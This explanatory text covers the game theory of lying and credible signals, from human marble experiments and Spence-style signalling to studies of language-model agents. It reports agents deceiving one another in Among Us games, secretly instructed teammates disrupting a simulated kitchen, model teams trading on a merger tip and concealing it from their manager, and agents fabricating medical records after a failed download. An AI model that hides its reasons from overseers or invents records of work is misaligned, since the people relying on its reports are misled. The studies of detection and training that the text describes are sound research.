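*Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) tested whether people fit their lies to what the listener will believe. A sender drew ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and told a receiver how many were red. The receiver could accept the report or reject it as a lie. In one version, an accepted report of seven red marbles earned the sender 7 points and the receiver 3, whether or not it was true. If the receiver caught a lie, the sender lost 5 points and the receiver gained 5. Receivers who rejected a true report earned 5 points less than they would have by accepting it.

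The players' goal was to win by as many points as possible. With that goal, a receiver should reject a report of *k* red marbles if the probability that it is a lie is greater than

5 ÷ (5 + 2*k*)

To justify a challenge, the receiver must see at least a 26% chance that a report of seven is a lie, compared with 56% for a report of two. A sender who expects larger claims to be challenged on less suspicion has a reason to keep lies modest.

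In the first experiment, 212 participants each played 100 rounds, alternating between the two roles. They believed they were playing against another person, but their opponent was a computer program. Both players could see the share of red marbles in the box, which differed between groups. The table shows the version in which senders earned points for red.

| Red marbles in the box | Average false report after drawing five red | Report that receivers were most likely to accept |
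|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 4.6 |

Senders told bigger lies when the box made big numbers more plausible, and receivers were more willing to accept big numbers from those boxes. The figures for false reports come from lines fitted to all the draws and include honest mistakes, which may be why the first is below five. The pattern counts against two simpler accounts of lying. If people only disliked telling large lies, they would add a little to the truth whatever was in the box. If they thought receivers challenged reports at random, they would always tell the largest lie.

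In the first experiment, senders could have been relying on their own sense of what was plausible. The second experiment, with 258 participants, separated the sender's beliefs from the receiver's. The receiver saw only some of the marbles through a window, while the sender saw the whole box and knew what the receiver could see. For example, 20% of the marbles in the box might be red, but 80% of those in the window. The receiver's view accounted for about 12% of the variation in the size of lies, and the sender's own view for 0.3%. Senders also lied more often when the window made the receiver easier to fool.

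Oey and colleagues conclude that both senders and receivers are at least second-level reasoners, though they could not establish an upper limit from their data. The evidence is good for receivers. They distrusted high numbers when senders earned points for red and low numbers when senders earned points for blue, so they were taking the sender's motives into account. The evidence is less clear for senders. To fit a lie to the window, a sender has to consider the receiver's beliefs about the marbles, but not the receiver's beliefs about the sender. A sender could even have copied the proportion in the window without thinking about the receiver.

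The results are also averages over many people, and taking turns in both roles may have encouraged participants to think about the other side. Even so, the results suggest that people use some nested reasoning, but not much. Oey and colleagues cite an estimate by Camerer, Ho and Chong that people reason about 1.5 steps ahead on average. If that holds for lying, one or two extra steps would often be enough to gain an advantage over a person.

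### Beliefs in games between language models

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, measured how beliefs change when language models try to deceive one another. It covers 8,718 games of a text version of Among Us, played by 21 models. Just before and just after the discussion in each meeting, the software asked every surviving player how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. The thesis scores an impostor's deception as

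average suspicion of the impostor before the discussion − average suspicion after it

A positive deception score means that the crewmates suspected the impostor less after the discussion. When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative average scores, with suspicion of the impostor rising by an average of 0.5 to 16.7 percentage points. In games between different models, crewmates' success correlated strongly with how well they identified impostors (*r* = 0.81), but impostors' success correlated only weakly with their deception scores (*r* = 0.22). Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing and surviving, not by changing what others believe.

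The lies may have worked despite the negative scores. A discussion brings out what witnesses saw, so suspicion of a guilty player would probably rise even if that player said nothing. Suppose suspicion would have risen from 30% to 60% if the impostor had kept quiet, but a good alibi held it to 35%. The thesis would score this as −0.05, although the alibi worked well. The alibi was deceptive by Sobel's definition, which compares a message with what another message would have achieved. To measure the lie's effect, researchers would need to rerun the meeting with the impostor silent or honest.

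The software also did some of the players' reasoning for them. It gave impostors three cover stories to choose from and rejected statements that gave them away. It checked players' claims against a record of their movements and could add the words "LIE DETECTED" to a listener's prompt, which may have increased suspicion of impostors who lied. Mirakhor added such aids because the models otherwise struggled to keep track of events. When agents kept free-form notes, their hallucination rate was 64.5%, with errors such as mentioning rooms they had never visited. A structured record reduced the rate to 7.8%.

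Mirakhor's claim that detection is solved seems too strong for games with two impostors. Crewmates won 92% to 94% of games with one impostor, but only 46% when four crewmates faced two. The detection score, which is 1 minus the average squared error of a player's beliefs, fell from 0.87 in the easiest setup to 0.75 in the hardest. A crewmate with five other players, two of them impostors, could score 0.76 just by giving each a 40% chance of being an impostor.

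The thesis attributes the success of paired impostors to their covering for each other, but the rules could explain much of it. Impostors win once there are as many impostors as crewmates, so against four crewmates a single impostor needs three kills, while a pair needs only two and can split them.

None of these measurements directly tests nested beliefs, because the software asked players who the impostors were, not what the other players believed about them. An impostor could lower suspicion by luck, or know how much others suspected it and still fail to change their minds. Researchers could ask each impostor, at the same two points, how strongly each crewmate suspects it, and compare the answers with what the crewmates report. They could then change what the impostor is told about those suspicions and see whether its story changes, much as Oey and colleagues varied what the receiver could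 see and looked for changes in the sender's lies. The Confidence Game came closer to testing nested beliefs, since it showed that gpt-oss-120b underestimated its user's trust.

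## What makes a signal believable

An agent that receives a signal can ask whether the sender would have sent it even if it were false, rather than keep adding layers of reasoning about what the sender thinks the receiver thinks. "I share your goal" fails this test because allies and rivals can say it equally easily. A signal is informative when the sender has more to lose, or less to gain, from sending it falsely than from sending it truthfully.

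### Costly signals

Suppose Theo can back up his words by spending hours writing extra tests for the payment service. Each hour lowers his payoff by 1 if he is an ally, who wants the tests anyway, and by 2 if he is a rival, who would rather work on his own project. Winning Mara's trust raises his payoff by 3 in either case. If she trusts only reviewers who put in at least *s* hours, an ally gains 3 − *s* by meeting her requirement and a rival gains 3 − 2*s*.

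| Hours required | Ally's gain | Rival's gain | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Both |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | Only allies |
| 4 | −1 | −5 | Neither |

Any requirement between 1.5 and 3 hours separates the two types. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) used this logic to explain why employers might pay more for education even if it taught nothing useful. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and a given amount of education costs the abler workers half as much. If employers pay 2 only to people with enough education, only the abler workers get that much education, which confirms the employers' belief that educated workers are worth more.

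The signal can be wasteful. In Spence's example, the abler workers must spend at least 0.5 on education, which leaves them with 1.5 at most. Without the signal, employers would pay everyone the average, which is more than 1.5 if fewer than half of the workers are less able. Both groups would then be better off if nobody signalled, but if only one abler worker skipped education, that worker would be paid as a less able one.

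A signal that relies on effort stops working when honest and dishonest agents can send it equally easily. Detailed summaries of twenty files are fair evidence that a human reviewer read them, because inventing plausible ones is hard work, but a language model can invent a summary about as easily as it can write a true one. The agents that made up medical records after a failed download produced documents with all the right parts, so length and polish are weak evidence that an agent did the work.

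### Claims that the listener can check

Spence uses "signal" only for things the sender can change, and calls the things the sender can't change "indices." A log of opened files is an index if the agent can't edit it. What should Mara conclude if Theo could show her such a log and doesn't?

Suppose every number of opened files from 0 to 20 is equally likely, and Theo wants Mara to think he opened as many as possible. If she took silence to mean the average, 10, any reviewer who had opened more than 10 would show her the log. Only reviewers who had opened 10 or fewer would then stay silent. Their average is 5, so anyone who had opened 6 or more would show the log too. The argument repeats until only a reviewer who opened nothing has no reason to show the log, so Mara takes silence to mean zero.

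*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller of apples who can be vague but can't lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who chooses which of many facts to reveal. Buyers in the model assume the worst about anything he leaves out, so he does best to reveal everything.

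The argument holds only if claims are easy to verify. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which a patient can't easily test. A seller whose quality is hard to verify can instead guarantee something visible, such as repairs if a car breaks down.

The listener must also know that the speaker has the information. Suppose the logging system was switched off half the time, and Mara can't tell when. Some silent reviewers now have no log to show, so she can't assume that a silent reviewer is hiding a low count. In equilibrium, reviewers with a log show it if they opened 9 or more files. Silent reviewers, with or without a log, opened 8.2 on average, so Theo, whose log shows 8, does slightly better by keeping quiet.

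Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can infer only that the rest are no better.

People are often less suspicious of silence than these models assume. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average.

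### Penalties for lying

Agents can fake many claims, but they have some disincentive to do so. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a disincentive to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. It could be the risk of a fine after an audit, the work of doctoring the accounts, or the dislike of lying that Gneezy's experiment revealed.

In the cheap-talk version, Theo wanted a delay a day and a half longer than the service needed, so he couldn't credibly give Mara an exact figure. Now suppose that exaggerating by *x* days also costs him *k* × *x*², and that Mara subtracts *x* days from whatever he says. If he adds a little more to his claim, the delay grows by the same amount. With his bias written as *b*, that is worth 2*b* per extra day to him, and the larger lie costs him 2*kx* per extra day. He stops when the two are equal:

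*x* = *b*/*k*

If *k* is 1, he exaggerates by a day and a half, and Mara subtracts that amount and sets exactly the delay the service needs. If *k* is 0.5, he exaggerates by three days, and she still corrects for it. His exaggeration is zero when the service needs no delay and grows towards these levels, which equal *b*/*k*, as the needed delay increases.

The formula fails at the top of the range. If *k* is 1 and the service needs 29 days, Theo would have to claim 30.5, but the longest possible delay is 30. Those who need the longest delays therefore make the same claims, and Mara can't tell them apart. Kartik proves that some of this pooling remains however large the penalty for lying. It almost disappears when the penalty is very large, while a very small penalty leads to extreme exaggeration and a great deal of pooling.

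Exaggerating hurts Theo and gains him nothing, since Mara sees through it. But he can't safely stop, because if he gave her the true figure, she would subtract a day and a half from that too. An honest agent is therefore worse off when its listener expects everyone to exaggerate.

### Reputation

Spence's job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, so the price of the signal has to do the same job. Agents that meet often have another reason to be honest. Suppose a lie gains Theo 2 today, but Mara then stops trusting him, which costs him 1 in every later round. His discount factor, *δ*, is the weight he gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. The future cost of the lie is

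*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + … = *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

This is at least 2 only if *δ* is at least 2/3, so Theo lies if he is less patient than that. *δ* can also be read as the chance of another round. If the chance that Theo and Mara will work together again after each round is less than two-thirds, reputation alone won't stop him from lying.

The calculation assumes that Mara always discovers the lie. Suppose instead that she discovers Theo skipped twelve files only if one of them contains a serious fault, and that the probability of such a fault is about 22%. The expected penalty shrinks in proportion, so *δ* must be at least 0.90.

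Reputation also fails when Mara and Theo both know which round will be the last. Theo has no reason to be honest in that round, so Mara won't trust him in it. He then has no trust to lose by lying in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Renamed and copied agents

An agent that can change its name can leave a bad reputation behind. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a large online group whose members meet at random. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Members with permanent names can all cooperate and punish anyone who defected in the previous round, but when names are free, a member can defect and return as a stranger.

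The group can deter this by treating strangers badly. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers must cooperate with established members who sometimes defect on them. A member who defects and then changes names loses as much as the defection gained, but genuine newcomers suffer the same loss. If a share *α* of members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the group loses a fraction *α*/(2 − *α*) of the benefits of full cooperation, or about 5% when 10% leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes.

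An entry fee would also discourage name changes, but a fee high enough to deter rich members could keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, then certifies a new name without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members can stay anonymous but can't start over under another such name, and they have reason to distrust anyone who declines to use one.

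Copying makes this harder because one operator can start many agents, so a rule of one name per agent would not limit the number of names. An agent's record is also a poor guide to its future behavior if its owner can give it a new goal. Anthropic notes that an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will".

A reputation shared by all the copies would weaken each copy's incentive to protect it, as in Holmström's team problem. Suppose ten copies with separate payoffs share the losses from lost trust equally. A copy that lies still gains 2 but loses only 0.1 in each later round, so *δ* must be at least 20/21, or about 0.95, to deter it. If one operator receives all the gains and bears all the losses, a *δ* of 2/3 is again enough. This is a reason to attach the reputation to the operator, although the operator must then be able to control its agents.

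Copies of an agent tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". One copy's lie may therefore give a listener stronger evidence about other copies in the same position than one person's lie gives about a colleague.

### Rules that remove the reason to lie

Mara could also look for rules under which nobody gains by lying. Allan Gibbard, Roger Myerson and others developed the revelation principle in the 1970s. By this principle, for any equilibrium of a game with private information, there is another game with the same outcomes in which each agent simply reports its type to a mediator and honest reporting is an equilibrium.

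The mediator achieves this by promising to strategise on each agent's behalf. In their price negotiation, Mara reports that she would pay up to $600, and Ines that she would accept as little as $400. The mediator converts these into the $483 bid and $517 ask that they would have chosen themselves. Neither can gain by lying, because the mediator already exaggerates for her by the best amount. But the bid is still below the ask, so they miss a deal that both want.

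The principle lets a designer find the best rules by considering only those that make honesty an equilibrium. Honest reporting can only reproduce what some set of rules could already achieve, so the principle doesn't make every efficient outcome attainable. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out full efficiency in bargains like this one. When an agent's effort is hidden, the contract must still give the agent a reason to work.

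The mediator also has to keep its promise. If Mara suspected that it would tell Ines about the $600, she would have a reason to report less.

### How suspicious a listener should be

When none of these safeguards is available, the listener has to judge the message itself. Two of Anthropic's August 2026 tests, described earlier, require different kinds of caution. In one, a single scout out of four lied, and in the other, a single agent might hold the decisive fact.

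In the scout test, the listener made ten to fifteen decisions per run. Anthropic compared the models with two policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that dropped a scout once two others had contradicted it. Anthropic ran the hidden-facts test 400 times per model, and each group ended its discussion with a vote. An agent with a decisive fact had to recognise its importance and mention it, and the others had to weigh it above their existing agreement.

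A listener that ignored every claim with only one supporter would do well in the first test and badly in the second. Suppose the shared facts make option A twice as likely as option B to be right, and one agent then reports something that favours B. An honest agent would make this report 80% of the time if B were right and 10% of the time if A were right. A liar would make it 50% of the time either way.

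| Chance that the agent is honest, in the listener's view | How much likelier the report is if B is right | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5 times | B |
| 40% | 1.8 times | A |

Reducing trust from 90% to 40% protects the listener from a liar, but it also makes the listener dismiss an honest agent that has the decisive fact. More suspicion can't restore information a sender left out, as when an agent reports the same high confidence on easy and hard tasks.

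A better rule would treat contradicted claims differently from unconfirmed ones. Other scouts contradicted the liar, whereas nobody had evidence against the lone agent's fact. Anthropic compares this to the way courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Contradictions help only if honest sources report on the same subject as the liar and outnumber it, so this rule would not catch a liar reporting on something nobody else had seen.

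### Teams with a misaligned member

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) measured how much suspicion harms a team. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to cook and serve as many soups as possible in a simulated kitchen, and they could chat as they worked. In most of the 720 runs, one agent had secret instructions to disrupt the work about 30% of the time while staying cooperative in conversation. A "reneger" promised one thing and did another, a "misallocator" took over its teammates' jobs, and a "disruptor" left ingredients on tables where they slowed everyone down.

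The other agents were given one of two prompts. The milder one asked them to point out bottlenecks and question the teammate involved. The stronger one also asked them to identify who was causing a problem and confront that agent directly.

| Misaligned member | Soups, milder prompt | Soups, stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

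The stronger prompt helped most against the disruptor, but it reduced the output of teams with no misaligned member by 37.5%. Agents in those teams mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure and interrupted one another with complaints. On these figures, if a disruptor were the only threat, the stronger prompt would do more good than harm only if at least 59% of teams had one. If the three kinds of misaligned member were equally common, at least 73% of teams would need to have a misaligned member.

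These figures seem to come from one of the three kitchens. Across all three, teams under the milder prompt averaged 7.4 soups with no misaligned member and 4.7 with a disruptor. The stronger prompt changed how agents spoke as well as how suspicious they were, so some of the loss may come from the interruptions, and an agent that investigated quietly might do less damage.

Identifying the misaligned agent was not enough for teams to recover. Teams directed a correction at that agent in 88% to 97% of runs, depending on its type. At least one message both corrected the agent and described what had gone wrong in 61% of runs with a reneger, but only 31% with a disruptor. Teams recovered clearly from the reneger but hardly at all from the disruptor, to which they often repeated the same request without adding information about the state of the kitchen.

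Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on combining blame and diagnosis in one message. The teams couldn't change the misaligned agent's behaviour, so a diagnosis was useful mainly for helping the others work around it. But the researchers didn't control which messages the agents sent. A reneger's disruption is easier both to describe and to work around, which could explain why these messages and recovery occurred together even if the messages didn't cause the recovery.

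### Training groups against deception

Another approach is to train the agents that send the messages. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated trading firm. An agent, or a team of three, received a secret tip about a merger, decided whether to trade on it, and explained the decision to a manager. In the teams, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the trade and wrote the report. The prompts did not tell the agents to use the tip or hide it. The study covered seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, under four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure.

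Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams did so in 68.2%. The table shows how often both traded, hid the reason in their report, and kept up the deception when the manager asked directly.

| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 62% |
| After training on honest answers | 16% | 30% |
| After the researchers' method, PACT | 6% | 15% |

Working in a team mainly made the agents more likely to trade. Among those that traded, about 91% of both single agents and teams concealed the reason in their first report.

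The honest answers used in training had nothing to do with insider trading. PACT adds a second stage, in which a small model trained on such answers acts as the teacher. The student, often a larger model, writes its own answers to further prompts, and training adjusts its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. If the student gives word *v* probability *p*(*v*) and the teacher gives it *q*(*v*), training reduces

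the sum over all words of *p*(*v*) × log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

The penalty is large when the student assigns a high probability to a word that the teacher assigns a low probability, such as the first word of a false excuse. Because the student writes the answers, training corrects the mistakes that the student tends to make.

The first stage of training reduced trading more than it reduced lying by the teams that still traded. Afterward, teams traded in 37% of runs and lied throughout in 30%, so about four in five of those that traded still lied throughout, down from about nine in ten. A manager would see fewer false reports, mostly because fewer teams traded.

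Averaged over all conditions, PACT improved on the first stage for every model, but it did not do so in every setting. When Llama 3.1 8B worked in a chain of three agents and faced a high risk of being caught, sustained deception was 12% after the first stage and 14% after PACT. Under a threat to the firm's survival, teams across all seven models sustained the deception in 28% of runs after PACT, down from 87% before training. The models kept most of their general ability, and the largest loss on three standard tests was 3.2 percentage points.

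These teams deceived their manager, not one another, so the results don't show whether the training would make teammates more honest with one another. They do suggest that a manager should be careful about treating agreement among team members as evidence, because members who had read one another's messages could give the same cover story. Anthropic's scouts reported separately, so their reports could expose a liar.
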